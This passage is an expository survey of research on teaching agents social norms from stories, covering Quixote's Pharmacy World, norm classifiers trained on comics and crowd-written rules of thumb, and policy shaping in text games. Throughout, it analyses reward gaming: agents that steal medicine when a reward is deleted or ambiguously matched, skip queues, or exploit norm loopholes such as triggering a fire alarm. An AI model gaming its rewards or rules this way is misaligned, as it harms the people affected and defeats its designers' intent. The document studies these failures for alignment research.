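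In the game *9:05*, a man wakes up and has to go to work. In the story written for it, the teller has a Pop-Tart for breakfast and takes a shower before starting work. Peng and colleagues compared agents trained with and without a story in this game and in two others, about buying clothes and getting medicine, over 20 runs each:

| Game | Games won (with story / without) | Average steps | Average "common sense" score |
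|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | 100% / 100% | 16.30 / 7.25 | 3.90 / 0.40 (maximum 4) |
| Shopping | 100% / 100% | 12.35 / 6.30 | 3.70 / 0.90 (maximum 4) |
| See Doctor | 95% / 95% | 19.15 / 14.30 | 6.70 / 0.70 (maximum 8) |

The agents with stories took longer and won just as often. But the "common sense" score, like consistency in Robbery World, measures little besides whether the agent followed its story. In *9:05* the agent earns 2 points for eating the Pop-Tart and 2 for taking a shower, the two things the story mentions. In the other games it also earns points for steps that come from the story.

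The human ratings are better evidence. At least 10 people compared the agents in each game, and most thought the agent with the story showed more common sense. The split was 64% to 9% in *9:05* and 67% to 8% in the shopping game, with the rest undecided. In the medicine game it was 54% to 23%, which was not significant.

Peng and colleagues also deliberately left out the order of events, so that the agent could discover by trial and error which orders the game allows. This works when the game enforces the order, as with finding clothes before wearing them. But many social rules are about order, and a customer can physically go to the counter without queuing first. A plot graph can include the rule that queuing comes first, which the single-story graph that Peng and colleagues build can't.

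Using one story makes it easy to specify a character. Peng and colleagues wrote stories for a thief, an adventurer, a lazy bum and a thug, and trained an agent on each in a fantasy game. In the thug's story, he finds a watchmaker who cheated him and hits the man, who falls dead. Every agent won all its games. People asked to pick out the agent that matched a description did best with the thug, at 73%. The method taught murder as easily as harmless behavior. When the researchers had ChatGPT write the stories instead, they left out the thug because ChatGPT would not write about violence, and that restriction was the only safeguard.

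A single story also cannot be used to separate a norm from one person's habit. The agent is rewarded for whatever the teller mentions, so Pop-Tarts count as much as washing. There is also no second story to fill in what the first leaves out. The story for *9:05* goes straight from the shower to work, so the agent earns nothing from it for getting dressed, even though the game lets the player change clothes.

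A designer could restore some agreement by collecting several stories and keeping the facts they share. Applied to ChatGPT's three answers for *9:05*, this method might keep the keys, which all three mention, but the prompt had already mentioned them. It might drop getting dressed, which only one answer includes.

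## Testing an agent on misconduct the stories never mention

Robbery World could not show whether Quixote keeps an agent honest, because all of its stories were about a robber. Harrison and colleagues ran another test, Pharmacy World, in which an agent has to bring home medicine that it can either buy or steal. Every customer in the stories pays, and nobody tells the agent that theft is forbidden.

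### The errand

Pharmacy World is a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The bank holds money, and the pharmacy holds strong and weak drugs. The agent can buy the weak drugs with money alone, but it also needs a prescription from the doctor's office or the clinic to buy the strong ones. It must take the action Get Examined to get a prescription, and this action fails 25% of the time. The errand ends when the agent returns home with either drug, though the strong one is the better result.

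The agent can get money or drugs honestly by asking the teller or the pharmacist and then withdrawing the money or buying the drugs. It can also take them without asking first. If it steals the strong drugs, it can skip the bank and the doctor as well. Harrison and Riedl included the weak drugs so that an agent without a prescription could still finish the errand without stealing.

The plot graph has 13 events, such as going to the bank, getting a prescription and buying strong drugs. It generates 213 stories, which form a trajectory tree of 827 nodes. Harrison and Riedl drew the graph by hand rather than building it from crowd workers' stories, and they also matched its events to the agent's actions by hand. The test therefore doesn't show whether real storytellers would have agreed enough to produce such a clean graph, although Li and colleagues had tested that step separately.

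The hand-made graph also affects the rewards. Harrison and Riedl weighted a base reward of 10 by the share of stories that contain each event. Here that share is the fraction of the graph's versions that include the event, so it doesn't reflect how often people mention it. If no version includes both kinds of purchase, at least one of them earns 5 points or less. Theft receives the usual 1-point penalty for actions outside the story, but so does the request at the counter, because it is not one of the 13 events.

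### What the agent learned

The agent trained for 200,000 episodes. It began by acting at random 80% of the time, so it almost certainly stole often before it settled on a policy. What it finally did depended on the examinations. The chances in this table assume that one examination's result doesn't affect the next:

| Examinations | Chance | The agent's route |
|---|---|---|
| First succeeds | 75% | Clinic, bank, pharmacy (buys strong drugs), home |
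| First fails, second succeeds | 18.75% | Clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy (buys strong drugs), home |
| Both fail | 6.25% | Clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy (buys weak drugs), home |

All three routes match stories in the tree, and none involves theft. The last is the most interesting because the agent could have stolen the better drug but bought the weaker one instead. However, the designers had foreseen this situation and included a rewarded branch for it in the tree.

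### How people judged the agent

Harrison and colleagues also asked people to judge agents in Pharmacy World, which is useful because matching the stories was a weak test in Robbery World. The 83 participants made 199 comparisons. In each, they watched a replay of the Quixote agent and a replay of one of two other agents, then said which was more humanlike or that both were equally so.

One of the two other agents was a baseline that earned a reward only for returning home with drugs. The second, the "human" agent, copied what most of three human players had done on the same errand.

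| Compared with | Examinations | Quixote more humanlike | Other agent more humanlike | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None fail | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Baseline | First fails | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Baseline | Both fail | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| **Baseline, total** | | **74** | **20** | **14** |
| Human | None fail | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Human | First fails | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Human | Both fail | 8 | 20 | 5 |
| **Human, total** | | **14** | **42** | **35** |

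Participants preferred the Quixote agent to the baseline in 69% of comparisons, and the result was statistically significant in all three conditions. They preferred the Quixote agent to the human agent in 15%. When no examination failed, the Quixote and human agents behaved identically, yet 12 of 33 participants called one of them more humanlike. So some of the answers are noise, but probably not enough to explain Quixote's large lead over the baseline.

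After a failed examination, the human agent kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else, while the Quixote agent went to the bank between its two examinations because this was more efficient. Harrison and colleagues thought that finishing one task before starting another seems more humanlike, and suggested building this habit into future agents. The habit would make the agent more believable but not more honest, since nobody objects to a customer going to the bank between appointments.

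The participants weren't asked about honesty either. The baseline agent presumably stole, as Harrison and Riedl expected of any agent rewarded only for getting the drugs. But stealing would also have meant skipping the doctor and the bank, so participants may have found the baseline strange because of the theft or because of the missing steps.

### When the agent went back to stealing

To simulate story events that the program fails to match with any action, Harrison and colleagues deleted single events from the tree and retrained the agent. Most deletions did no harm, but when they deleted Withdraw Money, Buy Strong Drugs or Buy Weak Drugs, the agent stole.

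In Harrison and Riedl's description of Pharmacy World, the agent can steal money and drugs but not prescriptions. The three harmful deletions were therefore the only ones that removed the reward for an honest action with a dishonest alternative. The other deletions left all three rewards in place, so the agent's behavior after them is poor evidence that it was honest.

Harrison and colleagues explained the thefts by the cost of the extra step. The calculation below is a simplification that considers only what happens at the pharmacy counter and ignores walking and later rewards. Here w is the share of stories that contain the purchase:

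| How the program treats the purchase | Request and buy | Steal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches it correctly | 10w − 1 | −1 | Buy |
| Deletes it | −2 | −1 | Steal |
| Matches it to both buying and stealing | 10w − 1 | 10w | Steal |

With a correct match, the agent loses 1 point for the request and gains 10w for the purchase, which beats theft for any w above zero. After the deletion, the request and the purchase are two unrewarded steps, while theft takes only one. Raising the base reward would not help, because the purchase no longer earns it and a thief can collect all the later rewards that a customer can.

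When Withdraw Money was missing, the agent presumably stole from the bank and then paid the pharmacist with the money, since the tree still rewarded the purchase. If so, the agent had not learned that stealing is wrong, even though it paid the pharmacist.

Deleting Buy Weak Drugs probably led to theft only when both examinations failed. If so, a tester who watched 20 trips would have a 28% chance of seeing no theft. Harrison and colleagues avoided this problem by inspecting the learned policy, which also covers rare outcomes.

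The last row of the table describes the ambiguity test, which used automatic matching. Some double matches were harmless. For example, "Go To Pharmacy" matched both entering and leaving the pharmacy, but the agent can never do both from the same place. The program also matched "Buy Strong Drugs" to both "Purchase strong drugs" and "Pick Up strong drugs". Picking up the drugs without requesting them is theft, and if both actions earn the same reward, theft scores 1 point more than purchasing, however large that reward is.

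Harrison and colleagues suggested weighting the reward by similarity in such cases. If the event's similarity is s₁ to buying and s₂ to picking up, the agent will buy only if:

10w × (s₁ − s₂) > 1

Suppose half the stories contain the purchase, so w is 0.5. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, the left side is 1.5 and the agent buys. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.5 and the agent steals. A designer could fix the second case by more than doubling the base reward. But people often say they "picked up" a prescription when they paid for it. If enough storytellers used this phrase, the program could rate theft as the closer match, and a larger base reward would then favor stealing even more.

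### Unrewarded and forbidden acts

According to Georgia Tech's news release, Quixote's reward signal reinforces some behaviours and "punishes other behaviors". In Pharmacy World, the punishment for theft is 1 point, the same as for a polite request or a step along the street. The agent isn't forbidden to steal, but theft earns no reward and the agent avoids it because something else earns more points. It has no representation of theft as wrong.

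The original policy could not have shown this, because an agent with a rule against theft would also have paid. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) makes the general point that many reward functions often lead to the same behaviour. The deletions were informative because they removed the reward for paying, and an agent with a rule against theft would have kept paying anyway.

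An explicit punishment may not be enough to prevent misconduct. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, imagine an agent in a shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. If the shop catches the agent stealing, the agent loses 100. The agent gains 30 by buying the trinket and an average of 60 − 100p by stealing it, where p is the chance of getting caught. If we ignore a small charge for time, the agent does better to steal whenever p is below 30%.

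Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, calculate how large the penalties and rewards must be. They give a prohibited act −1, a merely permitted act 0, and a praiseworthy act up to 1. These ethical points are then multiplied by a weight and added to the agent's ordinary reward. In their example, an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path:

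| Policy | Ordinary reward | Ethical points | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage aside, even if it hits someone | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Throw it aside without hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Take it to a bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

A designer who wants the agent to use the bin therefore has to set the weight above 7. The algorithm finds this minimum, but only if an ethical policy exists and somebody has specified which acts are prohibited or praiseworthy.

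Another option is to take norms out of the reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses the reward only for the agent's task and writes the norms as logical formulas. Its algorithm looks for the highest-reward policy that satisfies the formulas, although it may find only a local optimum. In Pharmacy World, a formula could require that the agent never leave with drugs it hasn't paid for. Deleting Buy Strong Drugs from the tree would not affect this rule.

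Rules can have loopholes too. For example, an agent that must queue whenever there is a line could set off the fire alarm to empty the shop. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) discusses this kind of norm avoidance and proposes learning whether the agent was responsible when a norm stopped applying.

These methods are stronger than Quixote's rewards, but somebody has to think of each offence before writing a rule or penalty for it, which is the problem that stories were supposed to solve. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that might avoid this. It looks for constraints that no demonstration breaks but that rule out as many attractive alternatives as possible. None of the 213 pharmacy stories includes theft, although theft would save steps, so a program could infer that theft is forbidden.

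The inference has two weaknesses. The method learns a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so a single story about a shoplifter could prevent the program from learning the rule against theft. Storytellers also leave out harmless shortcuts, so if nobody mentions taking a taxi to the pharmacy, the program might conclude that taxis are forbidden.

### What Pharmacy World did not test

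Harrison and colleagues trained and tested the agent in the same world. Only the results of the examinations varied, and the agent had met every combination of results many times in training. The test covered one offence that the stories never mentioned, theft, which the researchers had built into the world and knew to look for.

The arithmetic suggests that Quixote should discourage any shortcut that makes the agent miss a well-rewarded event. This should include shortcuts nobody has thought of, which is an advantage over a list of bans. If a new pharmacy left other customers' bags on the counter, an agent that took one would miss the reward for buying the drugs. After training there, the agent would probably leave the bags alone.

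Quixote gives no such protection when the shortcut lies between two rewarded events. The 13 events in the graph don't include waiting in line. Suppose the pharmacy had a queue, and waiting took five steps while pushing to the front took one. The purchase would earn the same reward either way, so the agent would score 4 points more by pushing to the front. A graph made from real stories might include waiting in line, but only if enough storytellers mentioned it.

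A long wait could also make theft worthwhile again, even if the stories and rewards stay the same. Suppose buying the drugs earns 3 points and then returning home earns 10. A customer who spends k unrewarded steps at the counter finishes with 13 − k points. A thief loses 1 point for the theft and 1 for entering the house with no reward, for a total of −2. Ignoring the walk, which is the same for both, theft scores higher once the wait exceeds 15 steps.

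Harrison and Riedl also made sure that the agent could always finish honestly. If the pharmacy ran out of weak drugs, an agent without a prescription would lose a point for every step until it returned home with medicine, and stealing some would be the quickest way to stop the losses. A person could go home without the medicine, but doing so doesn't end the task in Pharmacy World.

The researchers also did not try the agent in a different kind of shop. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, designed norms that can be reused in different places. A norm such as "a buyer must pay with cash" refers to general roles and actions, and a separate mapping specifies who the buyer is and what counts as paying in a particular place. The program can then classify the agent's behaviour as fulfilling the norm, violating it or doing neither. A designer can apply the same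 norm in a bakery by changing the mapping. Quixote's tree contains only the steps of a trip to the pharmacy, so an agent sent to buy bread would need a new set of stories to learn to pay.

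## Learning to judge conduct from stories that show right and wrong

Quixote needs new stories for every errand, but a classifier that labels descriptions of acts as acceptable or unacceptable might not. If it has learned to reject leaving a pharmacy without paying, it might also reject leaving a bakery without paying. Because it learns from labels rather than from how often people do something, it can learn that a common act is wrong, but somebody has to supply the labels.

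### A comic that comes with its own labels

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, found stories that were already labelled. *Goofus & Gallant* is an American comic strip for children that dates from 1940 and appears in the magazine *Highlights*. It shows two boys in everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always behaves badly, so the character supplies the label. An invented strip might read:

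- Goofus eats the last two biscuits before his sister gets to the table.
- Gallant saves a biscuit for his sister.

The researchers collected 1,387 sentences from the 1995 to 2017 strips, leaving out older ones because manners had changed since 1940. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a program couldn't find every answer by looking for "Goofus". They trained four kinds of model on half the sentences and tested them on the other half. Two of the models, BERT and XLNet, were language models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

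| | Accuracy without training on the comic | Accuracy after training on the comic |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | – | 68.7% |
| Deep pyramid CNN | – | 75.4% |
| XLNet | 60.6% | 84.6% |
| BERT | 61.4% | 90.8% |
| People (20 participants) | 81.8% | – |

BERT's lead over people doesn't show that it judges manners better, because it had trained on nearly 700 of the comic's labels and the participants had not. The participants may also have been answering a different question. Al Nahian and colleagues gave them the same procedure used to label other texts, which asked people to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising. That is closer to a descriptive norm, which concerns what people usually do, while the comic's labels record what its makers approve of. For example, a boy who grabs the last two biscuits is behaving badly but not surprisingly.

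### Trying the classifier on other texts

Al Nahian and colleagues wanted a normative prior, a model that could bias an agent towards acceptable actions, so the classifier had to work outside the comic. They tested it on *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plot ideas for writers, and on fan-written summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. Five crowd workers labelled each event. An earlier version of the paper (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) gives some examples from *Plotto*. Trying to clear a friend accused of a crime counts as acceptable, and forging a friend's name to escape debts does not.

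| | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner label | about 74% | about 63% |
| BERT, trained only on the comic | 74.1% | 65.0% |
| XLNet, trained only on the comic | 54.3% | 73.1% |
| BERT, after further training on the new source | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| XLNet, after further training on the new source | 83.8% | 83.9% |

The first row is calculated from the error rates that Al Nahian and colleagues report. On *Plotto*, BERT correctly identified 53.5% of the events in one class, and 49.4% of the events it put in that class belonged there. If the class makes up a share x of all events, BERT missed 0.465x and wrongly added 0.548x. These errors made up 25.9% of all events, so x is about 26%, and a program that always chose the other label would be right about 74% of the time.

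BERT's 74.1% on *Plotto* is no better than giving every event the more common label. BERT had still learned something, because it gave the rarer label to 54% of the events where it was correct and only 19% of those where it wasn't. But without further training, neither model clearly beat the simple guess on both sources.

Further training helped a great deal, but the researchers didn't train a model on the new source alone, so their results can't show how much of the final accuracy came from the comic. The tests were also easier than real use would be, because the researchers dropped events that the workers disagreed about. This removed 38% of the 900 selected *Plotto* events and 44% of the 800 science fiction events. The classifier judges one sentence at a time, so it can't use context from earlier in the story.

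### Rules of thumb

A single label also leaves out the reason for a verdict. In *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) recorded such reasons by asking crowd workers to write one to five rules of thumb for each of 104,000 one-sentence situations, as if explaining the basics of good conduct to a five-year-old. The situations came from an advice column, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, each consisting of an act and a judgement of it. They then labelled the rules and acts on 12 attributes, including the person the rule applies to and how many people would probably agree.

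Here is an invented entry for the situation "opening my flatmate's bank letter because I thought it was mine":

| Rule of thumb | Applies to | Judgement (−2 to 2) | Anticipated agreement (0 to 4) | Social pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's wrong to read other people's letters. | narrator | −2 | 4 | strongly against |
| It's good to own up to a mistake. | narrator | 1 | 4 | in favour |
| You should forgive an honest mistake. | flatmate | 1 | 3 | left to the person |

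This format can represent a dilemma, since two rules for the same person may conflict. It also separates how good an act is from how much pressure people feel to do it. Forbes and colleagues call their rules descriptive because the rules record people's judgements, whether or not those judgements are correct. In Cialdini and colleagues' terms, however, most are injunctive norms, because they state approval or disapproval.

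Anticipated agreement is one worker's estimate rather than a count of opinions, and the estimates are unreliable. When evaluators relabelled randomly chosen rules from the dataset, their estimates matched the originals with a score of only 0.48, and their judgements of the acts matched with a score of 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match.

Forbes and colleagues then trained language models to write rules for situations and tested them on situations kept out of the training data. Evaluators rated the relevance of the rules from 1 to 3. The best model, T5, scored 2.78, compared with 2.00 for copying a rule from the most similar training situation and 1.25 for choosing a rule at random.

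The models were worse at producing a requested verdict. When the researchers specified attributes in advance, evaluators' judgements of T5's acts matched them with a score of 0.41. GPT-2 XL, a larger model, scored 0.51. Some of this shortfall must come from the labels, since people's own judgements matched so poorly. Still, T5 seems to have been much better at finding the right subject than the right judgement.

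### Two ways to reach the same goal

Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Stories*, turned rules from Social Chemistry back into stories. Crowd workers chose a rule and built a seven-sentence story around it. The final dataset has 12,000 stories in this format:

- Norm: It's polite to ask before you borrow something.
- Situation: Omar's drill has broken, and his neighbour Ruth keeps hers in an unlocked shed.
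- Intention: Omar wants to put up a shelf.
- Act that follows the norm: Omar knocks on Ruth's door and asks for the drill.
- Its consequence: Ruth lends it to him and finds him some screws.
- Act that breaks the norm: Omar fetches the drill from the shed while Ruth is at work.
- Its consequence: Ruth comes home early and can't finish her own repairs.

This example is also invented. Both acts get the shelf up, just as buying and stealing both get the medicine home in Pharmacy World, so a classifier can't distinguish the two acts by whether they achieve the goal.

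Emelin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to decide whether a single act followed or broke the norm. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers divided the stories into training and test sets in three ways. The first put the most unusual norms in the test set. The second tested the model on acts that contained none of 100 words found mainly in good acts or mainly in bad ones. The third tested it on stories whose good and bad acts had the most similar wording.

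| What the model sees | Unusual norms | No telltale words | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act alone | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| The act and the norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| The act, norm, situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Surface cues evidently helped the model, although Emelin and colleagues had told the workers to avoid emotionally loaded words. When the model was given only the act, its accuracy fell by four or five points on a test that made such cues less useful. When it was also given the norm and the context, its accuracy fell by only one to three points, so it was not relying on these cues alone.

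The 99% score is less impressive than it looks because workers tended to give good acts happy endings and bad acts unhappy ones, so a model could often infer the answer from the ending. This supports the earlier suggestion that outcomes in stories show which acts people approve of. But a classifier that relies on outcomes could misjudge small offences such as queue-jumping, which often go unpunished. An agent also needs to judge an act before doing it, when it can only predict the consequence.

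Al Nahian and colleagues did not control for word choice in this way. One of their models, the deep pyramid CNN, was originally designed to recognise positive and negative sentiment, and it reached 75.4% on the comic, so tone may explain part of the results. A classifier that had learned only tone would misjudge both of these invented sentences: "He smiles warmly at the pharmacist and slips a stranger's pills into his pocket" and "She screams at the toddler to drop the bleach".

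The three sources also share a narrow origin. The comic comes from one American magazine. About 94% of the people who contributed to Social Chemistry lived in the United States, as did 98.5% of the 130 people who wrote Moral Stories. Using both datasets adds little variety, because Moral Stories takes its norms from Social Chemistry and leaves out those that contributors marked as controversial or seldom accepted. A high score therefore shows agreement with a fairly uniform group about matters on which its members mostly agree. (Differences between cultures came up earlier, in the discussion of whose agreement a filter measures.)

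### Stating a norm that the text leaves out

In most stories, nobody has marked the good and bad acts or written down the norm. A program that could work out the norm would need far less labelling. Emelin and colleagues tried a simple version of this task. They gave T5 the two acts from a story, marked as following and breaking the norm, and asked it to state the norm. Evaluators found 71% of its answers relevant, compared with 99% of the norms people had written. Adding the situation and intention did not help, and adding the consequences raised the score only to 74%. In one story, a president can pardon a prisoner or shorten his sentence. The pardon is the good act, but one version of the model produced a norm against ever pardoning anyone.

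Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Story Morals*, asked for the general lesson of a whole story. They used 144 texts with an average length of 839 words, including folktales, summaries of books and films, personal stories from Reddit, and political news. They asked GPT-4 a series of questions about each text:

1. What happens in the story?
2. Who is the protagonist, and is this person a hero, a villain or a victim?
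3. Who is the antagonist?
4. What is the central topic, and how positive is the story?
5. What is the moral?

GPT-4 also completed one phrase ending in "is good behavior" and another ending in "is bad behavior". The second and third questions are about heroes and villains, which Quixote could not tell apart.

To evaluate GPT-4's morals for stories, Hobson and colleagues had students write their own and compared the meanings by computer. The median similarity, out of 100, was 25 between two students' morals and 37 between a student's and GPT-4's. A story can have several reasonable morals, so low similarity isn't necessarily a fault.

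They therefore also showed each story to three crowd workers, along with one moral from GPT-4 and two from students. A majority of them chose GPT-4's moral as the most applicable for 68% of the stories and as the least applicable for 11%. But the workers agreed on the most applicable moral almost exactly as often as they would by chance (a kappa of 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

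A short calculation suggests how both results can be true. Suppose each worker independently picked GPT-4's moral 62% of the time, whatever the story, and each student's moral 19% of the time. A majority would then pick GPT-4's moral for 68% of the stories, and all three workers would agree on 25%, close to the actual 27%. The workers may simply have liked GPT-4's style, in which case their votes are weak evidence of whether it understood a particular story.

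Hobson and colleagues also extracted morals from 1,760 folktales told by 54 cultural groups and grouped them by meaning. The morals clustered around greed, kindness, courage and justice, whereas the full texts clustered around kings, daughters, farmers and a shark. Grouping by moral therefore connected tales that share a lesson but not a plot, which Scheherazade could not do. Some of the morals, such as that stealing is bad behaviour, could serve as rules of conduct, but others, such as that courage overcomes challenges, would not help a robot decide how to act in a pharmacy.

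### Separating the norm from what the character does

In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to state norms. They took written statements of custom from different countries and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write scenes about them. The character follows the custom in some scenes, breaks it in others, and has not yet acted in the rest.

Suppose the custom is that guests take off their shoes at the door. In one scene a guest stands in the hall, in another he leaves his shoes on the mat, and in a third he crosses the carpet in his boots. The correct answer is the same custom each time, so the model learns that a character's behaviour doesn't determine the norm. Scheherazade has no such safeguard, and 60 stories like the third would give it a plot graph in which guests keep their boots on.

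Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 1,290 of these scenes, which cover 610 statements of custom from 124 countries and regions. To measure the result, they had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, score each stated norm against a reference norm, then converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. SafeWorld and CultureBank are collections of questions about customs in different places.

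| | New customs, same kind of scenes | SafeWorld | CultureBank | Moral Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.660 | 0.478 | 0.463 | 0.798 |
| Original model, shown three examples | 0.763 | 0.571 | 0.565 | 0.852 |
| Trained model | 0.828 | 0.586 | 0.597 | 0.831 |

Training helped most on scenes built the same way as the training data. On the two outside collections about customs, showing the original model three examples gave most of the same improvement, and on Moral Stories, showing it three examples worked better than training.

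The stated norms were useful to other models. When Zhang and colleagues gave them to the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the share of its SafeWorld answers with at least one claim matching the reference norm rose from 52.4% to 76.8%. The average share of matching claims in each answer rose from 31.7% to 53.2%.

Two people who checked a sample of 50 questions also found an improvement of 22 percentage points on the first measure (95% interval 9 to 35). But they scored the trained version 2 points lower than the one with three examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence therefore supports giving a model explicit norms much more strongly than it supports this particular training.

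Most of the questions in the SafeWorld test also don't measure whether a model can notice a violation without being told of it, which matters for unlisted misconduct. The instructions for these questions stated that somebody had violated a norm, and the norm-writing model had to identify which one.

### Newer models and changes of wording

The accuracies from 2019 to 2021 are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues also tested recent models on 2,315 multiple-choice questions from the social studies part of SOCIAL, a test of social norms. With no added norms, Qwen3.5-4B answered 94.0% correctly and Qwen3.5-27B answered 99.3%. The smallest version, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 67.9%. We can no longer learn much about the better models from multiple-choice tests like these. The Moral Stories scores suggest that stating a norm in free text is still harder, although those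 scores aren't comparable with percentages of correct answers.

Progress on that task is also hard to measure. On the same 1,000 Moral Stories test cases, the 2021 version of T5 scored about 0.25 for overlap in wording with the reference norms, and the model from NORMCRAFT scored 0.13. T5's higher score doesn't show that it stated better norms, because it had trained on thousands of norms from the dataset and could copy their typical phrasing.

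A classifier that judges conduct should also give the same verdict when only the wording changes. "He left without paying for the pills" and "He helped himself to the pills and went home" can describe the same theft. A tester could write several versions of each act and count how often the verdict changes. Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure this, because a classifier can be right about every sentence in a test and wrong about paraphrases of them. The similarly worded acts in Moral Stories test the opposite skill, telling different acts apart when the wording changes only slightly.

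A recent model's assessment of the same text can change from one run to the next. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna assess the same 483 SafeWorld answers twice. The two runs agreed 93.2% of the time on whether an answer contained a matching norm, but gave exactly the same share of matching claims only about 60% of the time. The overall averages moved by at most 1.8 points, so this hardly affects a comparison between two systems. It would matter more for an agent that has to choose its next action based on a single verdict.

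## Using a learned judge of conduct to guide an agent in text games

An agent can consult a conduct classifier before each action, which gives it a signal of how acceptable each possible action is in addition to its task reward. Al Nahian and colleagues built such an agent in 2021, using a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant* as its normative prior. Because the two signals are separate, a designer can write the task reward without accounting for social norms.

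### Combining the two signals

The classifier gives any description of an action two scores, good and bad. Al Nahian and colleagues first put these scores into the reward. One version multiplied the task reward by good, and another multiplied it by good − bad. But most actions in a game earn no task reward, and multiplying zero by a score still gives zero, so the agent gets no reward for helping a stranger unless the game already rewards it.

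They also tried policy shaping, which leaves the reward alone and changes the choice of action. The agent's network gives each available action a score, and the program adjusts it:

new score = score × (good − bad)

The program then turns the new scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. This table works through an invented choice at the pharmacy:

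| Action | Agent's score | Good − bad | New score | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push to the front | 2.0 | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | −1.0 | 55% | 5% |
| Wait in line | 1.5 | 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 | 1.5 | 33% | 59% |
| Pick up an old man's stick | 0.5 | 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 36% |

Without the judge, the agent would push in more often than not, but with it the agent usually waits. However, the formula discourages actions judged bad only when the agent's own scores for them are positive. If pushing in had a score of −2.0, multiplying by −0.5 would raise it to 1.0, so a bad verdict would make the action more likely.

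Policy shaping originally relied on people to label actions as right or wrong. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) replaced the labels with records of ordinary behaviour and used them to adjust the reward. The agent lost points for actions that people almost never take and gained points for actions that people nearly always take. This treats a descriptive norm (what people do) as an injunctive one (what people should do). The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the behaviour records came from simulated walkers programmed to behave well.

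### Three small worlds

Al Nahian and colleagues tested their agents in three small text games, each with a different conflict between the task and good conduct:

- In Playground World, a child collects sports gear, joins a team meeting and goes out to play. The child can also help or interrupt teammates, but the task requires neither.
- In Superhero World, a hero questions an informant and stops a bank robbery. Beating the informant and shooting the robber takes fewer steps than doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender.
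- In Clerk World, a post-office clerk finds and stamps forms. Each time the clerk helps somebody, one random form stops earning a reward.

The baseline agent learned from the task reward alone.

| World | Baseline | Verdict multiplied into the reward | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Learns that helpful acts are unnecessary | About 40% helpful acts (using good alone) | About 40% helpful acts |
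| Superhero | Prefers the violent route | Almost always takes the peaceful route | Takes the peaceful route more than half the time |
| Clerk | Highest task score, hardly any help | Hardly any help | Far more help, about 40% of the best task score |

Every agent reached the maximum task score in the first two worlds, so only Clerk World required an agent to sacrifice task score, and only policy shaping led it to do so. Helping earns no task reward there, and multiplying a reward of zero still gives zero, which explains why the other methods failed in Clerk World but not why one of them succeeded in the playground.

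To avoid wording the actions in their own agents' favour, Al Nahian and colleagues had 50 crowd workers describe them. They kept three descriptions of each action, and the program picked one at random at every step. The classifier's average scores show how weak its judgements were:

| Action | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
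| Prompt the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Walk south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

It rated annoying teammates almost as highly as helping them, and walking south as worse than beating the informant. On average it slightly preferred shooting the robbers to asking them to surrender. The agent's conduct also depended partly on who had described the actions. When the researchers held the wording constant in Superhero World, two of the three sets of descriptions produced an agent that strongly preferred acceptable actions. With the third set, the classifier mislabelled some actions and the agent mixed good and bad ones.

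### Thousands of situations with hidden labels

Commercial text adventures are a harder test than three purpose-built worlds. They contain thousands of situations written to entertain players, all described in text that a classifier can process. An evaluator can also label the harmful actions in a game's code without showing the agent the labels.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, had students label the morally relevant events in 25 games by Infocom, a leading publisher of text adventures in the 1980s. The students spent six months on more than 400,000 lines of code, recording whether each event was good or bad, whether it affected the player or others, and how serious it was. Murder is rated 3, theft 2, and trespassing or lying 1. An agent's harm score is the total for harm to others in one episode. The agent is never told which offences are on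 the list, but the annotators had to find them all, so this is not the strictest test for unlisted behaviour.

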